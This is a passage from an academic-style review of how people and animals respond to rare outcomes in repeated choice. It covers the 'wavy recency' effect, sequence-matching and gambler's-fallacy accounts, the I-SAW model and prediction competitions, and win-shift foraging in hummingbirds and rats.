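The 48 people are the students from Nevo and Erev's first experiment, so the evidence for the wave is partly a reanalysis of choices that had already shown people leaving the gamble after a +10. The reanalysis counts every +10, whether or not the student had taken the gamble, because the students saw both payoffs. That gives about ten per student, compared with the two or three that each received.

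Horowitz and Plonsky found the same low point in their online participants. It came three trials after the rare payoff in both the gain and loss problems, and the response then grew stronger over later trials. At least 25 people played each problem, which is too few to locate a peak precisely. But the low point means less gambling in one problem and more in the other, so a general drift in people's choices would not easily explain the agreement. Erev or Plonsky helped to collect each of the three datasets, so the datasets aren't independent of each other.

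### Why the delta rule and surprise do not produce it

Under the delta rule, as the worked gamble showed, the pull of a +10 is strongest on the very next choice and then fades. The +10 is 11 points higher than the common payoff, so if people see both payoffs, the gamble's estimated value k trials later is higher than it would have been after a −1 by

11α(1 − α)^(k − 1)

This advantage is never negative and never grows, whatever the learning rate. With α = 0.3, it is 3.3 points after one trial and 0.07 after twelve.

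A one-trial reaction to surprise doesn't produce the curve either. Some people who switch after a surprise will stay with their new choice, so the surprise can also affect later trials. But that effect weakens with time, so it doesn't explain why the attraction of a +10 is lowest on the third trial and then grows for at least eight more.

The two language models in Horowitz and Plonsky's study showed no wave. Almost all of their response to the rare payoff had disappeared by the second trial after it.

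People hardly follow the last payoff in these two problems when the analysis pools those who took the gamble with those who didn't. Horowitz and Plonsky compared each choice with that of an imaginary player who always takes whichever option paid more last time. In the gain problem, 69% of people's choices matched. Two unrelated series of choices would match about 68% of the time, because the imaginary player takes the safe option on about 90% of trials and people took it on 72%. In the loss problem, 67% matched, which is also what unrelated choices would give.

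### Looking for the last time this happened

Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev explain the wave by supposing that people look for patterns. In the simplest version, a person makes each choice in three steps:

1. She notes the last few payoffs from the gamble.
2. She recalls earlier trials that came after the same sequence of payoffs.
3. She picks the option that paid best, on average, on those earlier trials.

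An invented example shows what this does to a rare event. Suppose she matches on the last two payoffs, and the gamble's first ten payoffs are

−1, −1, +10, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +10

The ten payoffs average +1.2, so anyone who used all of them would take the gamble over a sure 0. On trial 11, however, the last two payoffs are −1 and +10. That sequence has occurred once before, on trials 2 and 3, and the gamble paid −1 on the next trial, so she takes the sure 0.

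If the gamble pays −1 on trial 11, the last two payoffs are +10 and −1. That sequence has occurred once before, and again the gamble paid −1 next, so she still takes the sure 0 on trial 12. If the gamble pays another −1 on trial 12, the last two payoffs are −1 and −1. That sequence has occurred six times before. A +10 came next twice and a −1 four times, for an average of about +2.7, so she gambles on trial 13.

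Just after a +10, she is in an unusual situation with few precedents, and those few will often include no example of an event that happens one time in ten. Once the +10 is too old to be part of the sequence, she is back in a familiar situation with many precedents, including the trials on which a +10 arrived.

Erev and Marx calculate the size of this effect at trial 64 of the loss problem for a person who matches on three payoffs. The gamble in this problem pays +1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise.

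| Payoffs on trials 61, 62 and 63 | Expected number of similar past trials | Chance that the gamble's average on those trials is positive |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 44.0 | 49.5% |
| −10, +1, +1 | 4.7 | 59.3% |
| +1, −10, +1 | 4.8 | 59.1% |
| +1, +1, −10 | 4.8 | 60.2% |

The gamble loses money on average, so a person whose precedents have a positive average takes it by mistake. This happens about ten percentage points more often if a loss has occurred in the last three trials. She is more willing to gamble just after a loss because she has rarely been in that position before, and on most of those few occasions no loss came next.

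The explanation accounts for the dip better than for the late peak. Someone who matches three payoffs should recover on the fourth trial after a rare event, as soon as the event leaves the sequence, and someone who matches four should recover on the fifth. Hochman and Erev (2013) got their best fit with sequences of four payoffs in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, which studied why people who have been rewarded only some of the time are slower to give up when the rewards stop. A mixture of people who match sequences of different lengths would produce a gradual climb, but a peak at 11 to 16 trials would require some of them to match ten or more payoffs.

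Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev themselves reported that the wave in the published data was more pronounced than their sequence rules had predicted. They therefore added a second process to their final model, which assumes that people follow sequences most of the time but sometimes respond to trends. The model fits the data, but they already knew the shape of the wave when they added the second process, so the fit supports the theory less strongly than a successful prediction would have. The sequence rules had predicted the dip and the later rise without the second process.

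Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev found that relying on experiences that followed the same sequence works better than relying on the most recent experiences in many kinds of changing environment. But matching sequences does harm in the laboratory gambles, because the payoffs there are independent and there is no pattern to find.

If wavy recency comes from searching for patterns, people who show it strongly should also be good at finding patterns that exist. Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu (2023), in *Cognitive limitation or sophistication*, tested this by giving the same people tasks with random payoffs, a gamble with a fixed pattern, and a battery of cognitive tests. People who found the real pattern more readily also showed more wavy recency when there was no pattern. Schulze and colleagues found no credible link between wavy recency and intelligence, memory capacity or thinking style, which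 counts against the view that it comes from poor memory. The evidence for pattern search is correlational, though, and doesn't show which kind of pattern people were looking for.

### When people see only the payoff they chose

Outside the laboratory, people often don't learn what the option they rejected would have paid. In *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, Plonsky and Erev found the wave under those conditions too, in a wide set of learning experiments, with its low point one trial earlier than when people see both payoffs. After a risky choice brought a rare gain, people's rate of risky choice was relatively high on the next trial, fell to a minimum on the trial after that, rose for about 15 trials and then declined.

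The first point is high compared with later trials, not with what people do after a −1, so it does not contradict the finding that people leave after a +10. With this kind of feedback, only people who took the gamble see its +10, and people tend to repeat their last choice whatever it paid. For that reason alone, their rate of gambling would start high and then fall as some of them drifted back to the safe option. The rise over the following trials needs another explanation, because drifting back could only lower the rate.

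Rare losses gave a different result, producing a wave when people saw the payoffs of both options but not when they saw only the payoff of the one they chose. Plonsky and Erev attribute the differences between gains and losses, and between the two kinds of feedback, to the way pattern-seeking combines with surprise and with the "hot stove effect". In the hot stove effect, people avoid an option after a bad outcome and so never learn that it is usually fine. Under the second kind of feedback, a person who leaves the gamble after a −10 stops seeing its payoffs and so has no new sequence to match.

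In the mice that learned the sound task, the effect of a rare reward also grew over later trials, and Sheng and colleagues found a similar pattern for punishments. When the same tone was repeated on the next trial, mice were more likely to switch after a common timeout than after a rare one. When other trials came in between, they were more likely to switch after a rare timeout. This reversal happened within a few trials, and rare rewards showed no sign of a dip, so it is probably not the same wave. The people in that experiment, whose only punishment was missing a reward, did not show the reversal.

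Whether people repeat or avoid a choice after a rare gain may well depend on details such as feedback and delay. In *On the nature of recency after rare event in decisions from experience*, Yang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) examined this question with far more data, 3 million choices by 8,000 people in 139 studies and 12 kinds of task. Earlier studies had found both repetition and avoidance, so they propose a framework that covers the direction of the effect, its size and how both change over time. In their conference abstract, they don't report which conditions lead to repetition and which to avoidance. They do write that researchers think the effect lasts for several choices and gets weaker, an assumption that the wave contradicts. To settle the question, an analysis this large would also have to separate people who received the rare gain from people who only saw it.

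### Waiting for an event that seems due

A much older explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a long run of one outcome the other is due, even though each outcome is independent of the last. A classic example, according to Schlegelmilch, Wills and von Helversen (2024) in *Reward Count(s)*, is an experiment D. C. Nicks published in 1959. People predicted, over about 400 trials, which of two colours a light bulb would show. One colour came up at random 70% of the time, and no money was at stake. The longer the run of the common colour, the more people expected the rare one. This is negative recency, because people moved away from a prediction that had just been right several times in a row.

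The gambler's fallacy easily explains the dip in the +10 gamble, since people who have just seen a +10 would think another isn't due yet. It may also explain when the peak comes. Gains with a one-in-ten chance come ten trials apart on average, so people might start to expect the next one at about that point.

However, the simplest version of the account, in which people always expect the +10 more the longer they wait, doesn't produce a peak. At every point after a given trial, people who saw a −1 on that trial have waited at least as long for a +10 as people who saw a +10, and often longer, so they should always be at least as keen to gamble. Seeing a +10 would reduce gambling at first and then gradually stop mattering, but it would never increase gambling. For a peak, people must expect the rare event after roughly the usual wait and then expect it less when it doesn't come. A reaction to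 surprise might explain why the dip is deepest on the third trial and not on the first, when the fallacy should be strongest.

Schlegelmilch and colleagues found some evidence that people do form expectations about the length of the wait. They recruited 299 people online and analyzed data from 262. On each of 24 trials, people saw a spot on a line that represented a digging site and predicted whether digging there would turn up a vase or nothing. One result came up on 75% of trials. A correct prediction earned 5 Thalers, the game's currency, except that correctly predicting the common result earned 13 in one condition, and correctly predicting the rare result earned 13 in another.

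At first, seeing the common result made people expect it again, as a reinforcement-learning model would predict. After they had seen a few rare results, they became more likely to predict the rare result as a run of common results grew longer. This tendency was strongest when the rare result paid 13 Thalers and weakest when the common result paid 13 Thalers. People were most likely to predict the rare result after two common results if the common result was a vase, and after three if it was nothing.

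The computer placed exactly one rare result in every block of four trials, so expecting a rare result after a run of common ones was not really a fallacy. A run of common results could never exceed six, and the longer it lasted, the more likely it was to end. Under this design, the chance of a rare result after three common ones was 40%. When the rare result paid 13 Thalers, predicting it at that point earned 5.2 on average, while predicting the common one earned 3. The experiment shows that people can pick up on run length even when their instructions direct them to something else, but it doesn't show that they would do so if payoffs were independent across trials.

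Schlegelmilch and colleagues classed only 48% of people as showing negative recency, with 35% showing positive recency and 16% always predicting the common result. They classified each person only by the direction of the trend in their predictions over a few runs, so someone who predicted erratically would have landed in one of the first two classes by chance. Their main analysis also differed from the one they had preregistered, and the evidence that reward size changed how negative recency developed was moderate (p = 0.025).

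The same researchers later reanalysed 90 studies of choices between a safe option and a gamble in *Negative Recency in Experience-Based Risky Choice and the Description-Experience Gap*. They found strong negative recency when people saw both payoffs after each choice, and its strength again depended on the size of the reward. These choices are closer to the +10 gamble than the vase task is. The effect of reward size suggests that people wait for rare events more eagerly when they care about them, which a rule that only matches sequences doesn't obviously predict.

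Szollosi, Donkin and Newell (2022), in *Toward nonprobabilistic explanations of learning and decision-making*, raise a more radical objection to both accounts. They argue that psychologists explain too much with ideas such as randomness and sampling. A person facing an unfamiliar gamble doesn't know that its payoffs are random draws with fixed odds, so she has to guess what governs them and then check the guess. She might suspect that the gamble pays after every ninth loss, or when she has stayed away for a while, and she may never consider that it is random.

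On this view, the wave could be an average over people testing different hypotheses, and perhaps no individual's choices follow it. Schlegelmilch and colleagues cite verbal reports, collected by other researchers in 2020, in which most people said they would begin by counting runs. Those reports fit both hypothesis testing and the gambler's fallacy. The weakness of the hypothesis-testing view is that it can fit almost any curve unless researchers find out which hypotheses people are testing.

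### Data that would separate the accounts

All of these accounts predict that people gamble less shortly after a +10, so more data on the dip won't decide between them. Comparing choices made equally long after the last +10 but following different sequences would help. For example, the last +10 is two trials back after both +10, +10, −1 and −1, +10, −1. Someone who counts the trials since the last +10 should treat the two cases alike, but someone who matches the last three payoffs to earlier sequences would draw on different precedents. The first sequence occurs on fewer than one trial in a hundred, so a researcher would have to build it into the experiment or search a database as large as Yang and colleagues'.

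Researchers could also vary what people learn early. One group might see +10s in pairs for the first fifty trials while another sees them well apart. Both groups would then get the same random payoffs. People who match sequences should return to the gamble after a +10 if they saw pairs and avoid it if they saw the +10s spread out. People who believe that a +10 can't be due again so soon should avoid it in both groups. This experiment wouldn't distinguish matching sequences from testing guesses, since people doing either would notice the pairs.

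To tell these accounts apart, researchers probably need to ask people what they expect. The estimates that Barron and Yechiam collected fit every account here, because they compare only the rounds just after a loss with the rounds just after a 0. Estimates at each delay after the rare outcome would be more useful. If rare events come to seem due, the estimate should climb with each common payoff. If people match on three payoffs, it should jump on the fourth trial and change little afterwards. Researchers would have to plot the estimates separately for each person, because jumps at different delays look like a steady climb when averaged.

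## Models built to predict the switching, and how they fared in competitions

Nevo and Erev built the inertia, sampling and weighting model (I-SAW) to explain why people often leave a gamble after a large win. In this model, a person usually repeats her last choice. A surprise makes her more likely to reconsider, and when she does, she relies on a few past outcomes that happen to come to mind.

The model assumes that surprise triggers change and that people rely on small samples. Results from several competitions to predict people's choices support the second assumption more firmly than the first.

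### How a small sample hides a rare event

If an outcome has probability p and a person recalls k past trials at random, the chance that they recall no example of it is (1 − p)^k. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* works through the case of a one-in-twenty event. A sample of 13 or fewer trials misses such an event more often than not, so most people who rely on samples that small will choose as if it couldn't happen.

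Psychologists call this underweighting of rare events, a term that describes people's choices rather than their beliefs. Students in Barron and Yechiam's experiment overestimated the chance of a rare loss, yet mostly chose the gamble that could lead to it.

Experience can lead people to underweight rare outcomes even when they have read the odds. In one experiment Erev describes, people chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20. They took the gamble about half the time before they saw any outcomes, and 65% of the time after five trials with feedback. When the rare outcome was a gain, feedback made people gamble less. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* reports a choice between a sure 2 and a gamble that paid 101 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise. People took that gamble on 55% of the first five trials and on 41% of trials once they got feedback, although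 the feedback added no information about the odds.

In the +10/−1 gamble, a sample of three trials contains no +10 about 73% of the time. Someone who recalls three trials and picks the option with the better average would therefore gamble about 27% of the time. Horowitz and Plonsky's participants gambled on 28% of trials, and Nevo and Erev's students on roughly a quarter.

### The I-SAW equations

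Erev, Ert and Roth (2010), in *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games*, give the model in full. On the first trial the person explores, which means that she picks an option with fixed odds that ignore experience. On every later trial she does one of three things:

1. She explores again, with probability ε (epsilon).
2. If she doesn't explore, she repeats her last choice with probability π^Surprise. Here π (pi) is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that measures her inertia.
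3. If she does neither, she picks the option with the highest estimated value.

The estimated value of option *j* mixes a small sample with the average of everything she has seen:

V(j) = (1 − w) × SampleMean(j) + w × GrandMean(j)

To form the sample, she draws one, two or three past trials. Each draw is the latest trial with probability ρ (rho), and otherwise all past trials are equally likely to be drawn. Both ρ and the weight w lie between 0 and 1, and all these quantities vary from person to person.

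Surprise depends on a gap between what has just happened and what happened before:

Gap = ¼ × [sum over both options of (|payoff now − payoff last trial| + |payoff now − average past payoff|)]

Surprise = Gap / (average gap + Gap)

Dividing in this way keeps surprise between 0 and 1. Unless she explores, the person always repeats her choice when there is no surprise, and the probability of repeating it falls to π when surprise is at its maximum. A delta rule updates the average gap, which starts near zero and moves a small fraction of the way towards each new gap.

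The formula uses absolute differences, so pleasant and unpleasant surprises of the same size count equally. It also includes the payoffs of both options, so a +10 is equally surprising to someone who received it and someone who only saw it. The model therefore accounts for the fourfold pattern, in which people switched more after every kind of rare payoff.

### The +10 gamble in the model

For example, a person might receive +10 from the risky option after it gave −1 on the previous trial. The new payoff differs by 11 points from the last one and by 9.9 points from the option's average of 0.1. The safe option always gives 0, so it adds nothing to the gap, which is (11 + 9.9)/4, or about 5.2. The long-run average gap for this gamble is 0.99, so surprise is 5.2/(0.99 + 5.2), or about 0.84.

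If the risky option instead pays −1 again, the payoff is the same as last time and 1.1 points from the average. The gap is 0.275 and surprise is about 0.22. For someone with π = 0.5, inertia is 0.5^0.84 = 0.56 after the win and 0.5^0.22 = 0.86 after the loss.

The return to the usual −1 after a +10 is also a surprise, of about 0.75. Inertia is then 0.59, so the model predicts extra switching two trials after the win as well.

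The prediction depends on sampling as well as inertia. A player who reconsiders after a +10 may well include that payoff in her sample, which makes the gamble look good. With three draws, ρ = 0.1 and w = 0.5, she picks the gamble about 47% of the time if the last payoff was +10 and 25% of the time if it was −1. Leaving exploration aside, her total stay rate is 77% after a +10 and 89% after a −1. The surprise rule alone produced a gap of 30 percentage points, and the sampling rule reduces it to 13.

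In the version Nevo and Erev fitted to their data, the two rules nearly cancel out. For this gamble, the model predicts that people will repeat the risky choice 81% of the time after +10 and 82% of the time after −1. The students repeated it 60% and 79% of the time. The model gets the direction right, but it predicts a difference of 1 percentage point, and the actual difference was 19.

This failure does not show up in a score that counts only directions. Nevo and Erev compared the predicted and observed sign of recency in 40 cases, and I-SAW was right in 38 of them. Without the surprise rule, it was right in 31. The surprise rule therefore helps the model predict the direction, but a prediction of 81% against 82% scores as well on this test as one that also gets the size of the difference right.

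The equations can produce a much larger effect. Again ignoring exploration, a person with π = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 who recalls a single trial would repeat the risky choice about 31% of the time after +10 and 64% after −1. It is hard to find one distribution of parameter values across people that fits both this gamble and all the other tasks.

### The market-entry competition

A better test is to predict choices that nobody has seen yet. Erev, Ert and Roth organised such a test in 2010, using games in which four people decided at the same time whether to enter a risky market or stay out. Entering paid 10 − kE + G, where E is the number who entered, k is a penalty for crowding and G is the result of a random gamble. Staying out paid a smaller random amount that averaged zero. The organisers compare the game to commuting, where driving is a good choice unless everybody drives.

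In the first stage, 120 students at Harvard each played ten games of 50 trials. They didn't know the payoff rule, but after each trial they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have paid. The organisers published the results for 40 games, along with several baseline models. Contestants then had to predict how other students would play 40 new games.

The organisers scored each model on its predictions of how often people entered, how much they earned and how often they switched, in each half of the game. They divided the squared errors by the variance expected from chance, so a score near 1 means the model's errors are about as large as random variation would produce. The table gives the baselines' scores on the first 40 games, from the correction that Erev, Ert and Roth published in July 2010 after a reader found an error in the switching rates.

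| Baseline model | How it works | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Delta rule for the chosen option, then softmax | 11.72 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | Delta rule for both options, then softmax | 7.66 |
| Normalised reinforcement learning | As reinforcement learning, with choices more random when payoffs vary more | 6.24 |
| Normalised fictitious play | As fictitious play, with the same adjustment | 4.19 |
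| Sampling and weighting | I-SAW without inertia | 3.31 |
| I-SAW | Small samples, with inertia that surprise reduces | 1.38 |

Reinforcement learning did much worse in this comparison, but the comparison was uneven. Students repeated their previous choice on more than three-quarters of trials, and none of the four reinforcement-learning and fictitious-play models had a perseveration term. The simplest of the four had its largest error, 19.14, on switching in the first half of the game. A constant bonus for repeating the last choice would probably have removed much of that error.

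The drop from 3.31 to 1.38 doesn't show how much the surprise rule contributed, because I-SAW adds inertia and makes it depend on surprise in the same step. A model with constant inertia would have separated the two effects, but the organisers didn't include one. They also designed I-SAW to reproduce eight patterns they had seen in these data, so a good fit was to be expected.

One of the eight findings was that people switched most when the good and bad results of the gamble were about equally likely. Erev, Ert and Roth take this as a sign that surprise triggers change. But someone who simply picks whichever option did better last time would also switch most in those games, because the better option changes most often there.

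### Winners with a surprise rule

I-SAW also did well on the new games, with an error of 1.174. The winning entry, described in *Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games*, had an error of 1.015. It kept the surprise rule and differed from I-SAW only in limiting people's small samples to the last six trials. It also beat I-SAW when its designers swapped the two sets of games, fitting the model to the second set and predicting the first.

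Researchers submitted 25 models, and the ten best combined small samples with surprise-triggered change. This is less impressive than ten independent discoveries would be, because the organisers had published I-SAW as a working program and encouraged contestants to build on the best baselines. Some contestants also entered several versions of one idea.

*Market Entry Prediction Competition 2010* (Hariskos, Leder and Teodorescu, 2011) describes three entries, all modifications of I-SAW. One added the assumption that people are more likely to recall the last very surprising trial, which on its own reduced the error on the new games by about 1%. Another added the assumption that people sometimes reverse their decision after a very bad result. This change clearly overfitted the old games, improving the fit to them by 11% but making predictions for the new games 6% worse.

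The runner-up started from a different theory. Gonzalez, Dutt and Lejarraga (2011), in *A Loser Can Be a Winner*, used instance-based learning, in which a person stores each payoff as a separate memory. A payoff that she has seen often and recently comes to mind more easily:

activation = ln[sum over past sightings of (trials since that sighting)^(−d)] + noise

The number d sets the speed of forgetting and is usually 0.5. An option's value is the average of its past payoffs, each weighted by the probability that that payoff comes to mind.

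This also leads people to underweight rare events. Suppose a gamble has given +10 on a tenth of past trials, evenly spread, and −1 on the rest. With a typical noise setting of 0.45, and ignoring the random part of activation, a −1 is about 32 times as likely to come to mind as a +10. The +10 then gets a weight of 3% instead of 10%, so the gamble seems to be worth −0.66 when it averages +0.1.

An earlier version of this model was not designed to explain switching. To explain it, Gonzalez and colleagues only had to add a borrowed rule that inertia equals π^Surprise, and they measured surprise against the remembered value of each option. So the surprise rule doesn't depend on small samples, and a modeller could add it to a delta rule just as easily.

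Gonzalez and colleagues entered two versions of their model. One gave each of the four players different parameters, 12 in total, and took second place. The other used the same three parameters for everyone and came eleventh. The simpler version did better on data from another competition, so a model's exact rank is a poor guide to how well it would predict choices in another task.

None of these models predicts the wave that appears in the trials after a rare outcome. In I-SAW, all trials before the latest are equally likely to enter the sample, so a +10 is no more attractive after ten trials than after three. The winning model fits the wave even worse, because a +10 drops out of its six-trial memory well before people's attraction to the gamble peaks. The competition didn't penalise this, because it scored models on average rates over 25 trials, not on choices after a particular payoff.

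### Later competitions and the missing surprise rule

Models that rely on small samples have won four choice prediction competitions, according to *Humans as intuitive classifiers*. The surprise rule doesn't seem to have had the same lasting success.

In the 2015 and 2018 competitions, contestants predicted people's choices between gambles, usually ones with stated odds. People chose 25 times in each problem and began to see outcomes after the fifth choice. The model to beat was BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools), which Erev, Ert and colleagues presented in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes it as combining partly biased mental sampling with sensitivity to average payoffs.

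A slightly extended BEAST with no machine learning won in 2015 (*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, 2019). The 2018 winner was a machine-learning system that took BEAST's predictions and the psychological ideas behind it as inputs. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winner's predictions correlated at 0.96 with BEAST's. An entry that relied heavily on BEAST and used no machine learning came second, and was not reliably less accurate.

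According to Plonsky and colleagues, choice in BEAST depends mainly on the average payoffs and on how likely an option is to leave the person regretting her choice. Neither is a reaction to surprise. The model also has four weaker mechanisms. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes a later sampling model that has no surprise rule and only two parameters, one for the size of the sample and one for how often the person fails to consider an option.

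The later competitions are weak evidence against the surprise rule, because it had little chance to improve predictions in them. In the main 2018 contest, models had to predict how often people in general chose each option, not what one person did after a particular payoff. People who leave a gamble after a win and return two trials later barely change an average over several trials. A modeller could therefore drop the rule and lose almost no accuracy, even if people do react to surprise.

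### What a plain delta rule can explain

The psychologists Mikhail Spektor and Dirk Wulff argue that a delta rule can explain much of what researchers attribute to small samples. They reanalysed two experiments by Yakobi and colleagues in which 246 people chose among a fairly safe option and two riskier ones. In one condition, the medium-risk option gave 2 points minus a tax of 0.8, with a 0.03 probability of losing 20 points. The other risky option gave 1.5 points untaxed, with a 0.06 probability of losing 20. A high tax pushed some people towards the more dangerous option, because it then gave the most points most of the time.

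Yakobi and colleagues explained this by proposing that people relied on small samples, which usually missed the accidents. Spektor and Wulff replaced the samples with a delta rule, which closely reproduced the average choice rates with a single learning rate of 0.16. When they fitted the model to one experiment and used it to predict the other, it beat every sampling model except an extended I-SAW, which did slightly better in one of the two experiments.

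They argue that the delta rule is simpler, because a person needs to remember only one number per option. It can also underweight rare events as much as a small sample can. With α = 0.3 in the +10 gamble, the estimate for the risky option stays above zero for only about four choices after each win. At least one of the last four payoffs is a +10 about 34% of the time, so this learner would prefer the gamble on about a third of trials. A learner that relies on a sample of three payoffs would prefer it on about 27%. Underweighting of rare events is therefore poor evidence for one mechanism over the other.

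Spektor and Wulff also fitted the model to each person separately and found that hardly anyone resembled the average learner. About 64% of people had learning rates of 0.15 or less, and 32% had rates of at least 0.85. The second group relied almost entirely on the last one or two payoffs. After an accident, these fast learners moved towards the safe option on the next trial and had lost that preference one trial later. The slow learners still showed it two trials later.

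But the rare outcomes in these experiments were all losses, and a delta rule and a surprise rule both predict switching after a rare loss. The data therefore can't show whether a delta rule correctly predicts what people do just after receiving a rare gain. Spektor and Wulff accept that no standard reinforcement-learning model can produce the wave, because people who show it seem to expect each payoff to depend on earlier ones.

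### Making choices noisier after a surprise

A modeller could keep the delta rule and let surprise affect the softmax. A surprised person would still learn that the gamble had paid well, but her next choice would be more random. If she normally repeats her choice 80% of the time, her chance of repeating it would fall towards 50%.

The normalised reinforcement learning model in the market-entry competition also makes choices more random, but it wouldn't help here. In Erev, Ert and Roth's model, randomness rises with the average shortfall, over all trials so far, between the payoff obtained and the best payoff available on each trial. Someone who has just won 10 got the best payoff available, so her shortfall on that trial is zero, which lowers the average and makes her next choice slightly less random.

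If the size of the latest surprise instead set the randomness of choices directly, the model would reproduce the fourfold pattern. Most students repeated their choice most of the time, so added randomness after any rare payoff would make them switch more often.

Lowering the inverse temperature β is not enough by itself, though, because it reduces the influence of learned value but leaves the perseveration bonus in place. With α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and a bonus of 1.33, the model reproduces the students' stay rate of 79% after −1. Even if β fell to zero after +10, the stay rate would still be 79%. To bring it down to the observed 60%, the surprise would have to weaken both habit and value to about a quarter of their usual strength.

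The 2025 data are harder to explain this way. Horowitz and Plonsky's participants repeated the risky choice 52% of the time after −1 and 33% of the time after +10. Noise can move a person's rate of repeating a choice towards one half but never past it. If someone would repeat the risky choice at least half the time after a −1, the model predicts that they will also do so after a win that raises the gamble's value, however much noise is added. An average over people with very different habits could fall somewhat below half, but to reach 33% the model would need many people who hardly ever repeat a risky choice.

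I-SAW can reproduce the drop below one half because it assumes that a surprised person goes back to a few remembered trials rather than choosing at random. Most of those trials show the gamble losing. A delta rule could also reproduce the drop if surprise made the perseveration bonus negative, but the modeler would then be adding the switching by hand.

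## Evidence from foraging animals, traders and lottery players

After draining a flower, a hummingbird has good reason to feed elsewhere next, however rich the nectar was. Leaving an option after a reward is called win-shift, and returning to it is called win-stay. If animals win-shift readily, a model in which reward always draws them back does not fully describe how they forage.

### Hummingbirds that leave the flower that fed them

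Cole, Hainsworth and colleagues (1982), in *Spatial Learning as an Adaptation in Hummingbirds*, tested eight birds of three species caught in Arizona. On each trial a bird fed from a single artificial flower, which appeared at random on the left or the right. Ten to twelve seconds later it could visit one of two flowers, one on each side, only one of which held sugar water. In the shift task the sugar water was always on the opposite side from the first flower, and in the stay task it was always on the same side. The researchers trained every bird on both tasks, half starting with the shift task and half with the stay task. A bird counted as having learned a task once it made at least 80% correct choices on each of three consecutive days.

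Every bird on the shift task learned it in fewer trials than any bird on the stay task. Learning to shift took between 24 and 200 trials, and about 120 on average. Learning to stay took between 282 and 1,240, and the average was over 600 even though one bird never reached the standard.

On the first day, the birds shifted about twice as often as they stayed, whichever task they were on, but this initial preference doesn't fully explain why they learned the shift task faster. When the birds changed tasks, their earlier training interfered with the new task, and both groups began with only about a third of their choices correct. The birds learning to shift then took 96 to 180 trials, while those learning to stay took 360 to 1,240.

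A delta rule with one estimate for each side predicts none of this. It would make a bird more likely to return to the side where it had just fed, so staying should have been the easier task.

### A flower that refills slowly

Leaving can be the better habit when food takes time to return. In an invented example, a bird feeds from two flowers, making one visit every five minutes. Each flower holds one drink and refills ten minutes after the bird empties it. If the bird alternates, each flower has had ten minutes to refill, so every visit brings a drink. If it always goes back to the same flower, every second visit comes too early and brings nothing.

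Most birds would fall somewhere in between. Let s be the probability that the bird leaves a flower after drinking there. After a drink, the next visit succeeds only if the bird leaves. After an empty visit, both flowers are full by the time of the next one, so that visit always succeeds. In the long run, the share of visits that bring a drink is

1 / (2 − s)

This is 1/2 for a bird that never leaves after a drink, 2/3 for one that leaves at random half the time, and 1 for one that always leaves.

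Now suppose the bird learns by a delta rule with α = 0.3, starts with estimates of 0.5 for both flowers, and always chooses the flower with the higher estimate. The first drink raises that flower's estimate to 0.65, so the bird goes back and finds it empty. The estimate falls to about 0.46, so the bird tries the other flower, where the same thing happens. The bird repeats this pattern indefinitely and drinks on half its visits, the lowest share the formula allows. It would do better if its choices were somewhat random, because it would sometimes switch flowers right after drinking.

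The rule goes wrong because it gives each flower a single estimate, which mixes visits when the flower is full with visits when it is empty. If the bird instead has one estimate for "a flower I emptied five minutes ago" and another for "a flower I have left for at least ten minutes", the same delta rule moves the first to 0 and the second to 1, and the bird always leaves after a drink. Win-shift is therefore evidence against a learner that ignores time, but it doesn't show that animals learn without prediction errors.

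Wild hummingbirds seem to keep track of time. Henderson, Hurly and colleagues (2006), in *Timing in Free-Living Rufous Hummingbirds, Selasphorus rufus*, put eight artificial flowers in the territories of three males in the Canadian Rockies. They refilled four flowers 10 minutes after the bird emptied them and the other four after 20 minutes. The birds came to feed every 6 to 10 minutes on average, so they could easily have returned to a flower before it was refilled. At the 10-minute flowers, the median visit came 12 to 14 minutes after the bird last drank from the same flower, compared with 20 to 21 minutes at the 20-minute flowers.

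Those medians make the match with 20 minutes look closer than it is, because they include repeat visits to flowers the bird had already found empty. When Henderson and colleagues counted only the first visit after each drink, the birds returned to the slower flowers before 20 minutes were up. They still returned later to the slower flowers than to the faster ones, and a learner with no sense of time can't reproduce that difference.

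Mistiming a visit matters less at natural flowers than at these, because nectar builds up gradually to a limit. A bee that returns early gets less nectar, and one that returns late gains nothing extra and may lose the nectar to a competitor. In the simulations in *How pollinator movement patterns emerge*, bees with a short working memory foraged less efficiently as the refill time grew, while bees whose memory span matched the refill time still did well.

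### Leaving after a reward and leaving because of it

Cole and colleagues fed the hummingbirds at the first flower on every trial, so their experiment can't show whether the birds left because they had been fed or would have gone to the other side anyway. Testing for negative recency would also require trials on which the first flower was empty. The lack of such trials matters when comparing the experiment with the +10 gamble.

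Experiments with rats suggest a serious gap between what reinforcement-learning models predict and how animals choose. Olton and Schlosberg reported in 1978 that rats in a radial maze, which has several arms leading out from a centre, learned to enter new arms far more easily than to return to arms where they had just found food. They explained this as a foraging strategy suited to food that runs out. Gaffan and Davies (1981), in *The role of exploration in win-shift and win-stay performance*, found that rats were more likely to go elsewhere after finding an arm empty than after finding food or water there. Reward made the rats more likely to return, as the law of effect predicts, but a strong urge to explore unvisited places outweighed this effect.

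Gaffan and Davies then changed the tasks so that all the arms were familiar when the rat had to choose, and win-stay became the easier rule. A modeller could describe these rats' choices with a delta rule and a negative perseveration bonus.

An experiment with levers doesn't support the foraging account either. Reed (2017), in *Retention period differentially attenuates win–shift/lose–stay*, trained hungry rats to choose between two levers. One rule required the rat to switch levers after food and stay after no food, and the other required the opposite. The rats did about equally well on both rules when the choice came soon after the outcome. After a delay, they did worse on the first rule than on the second, mainly because they found it hard to stay with a lever that hadn't produced food.

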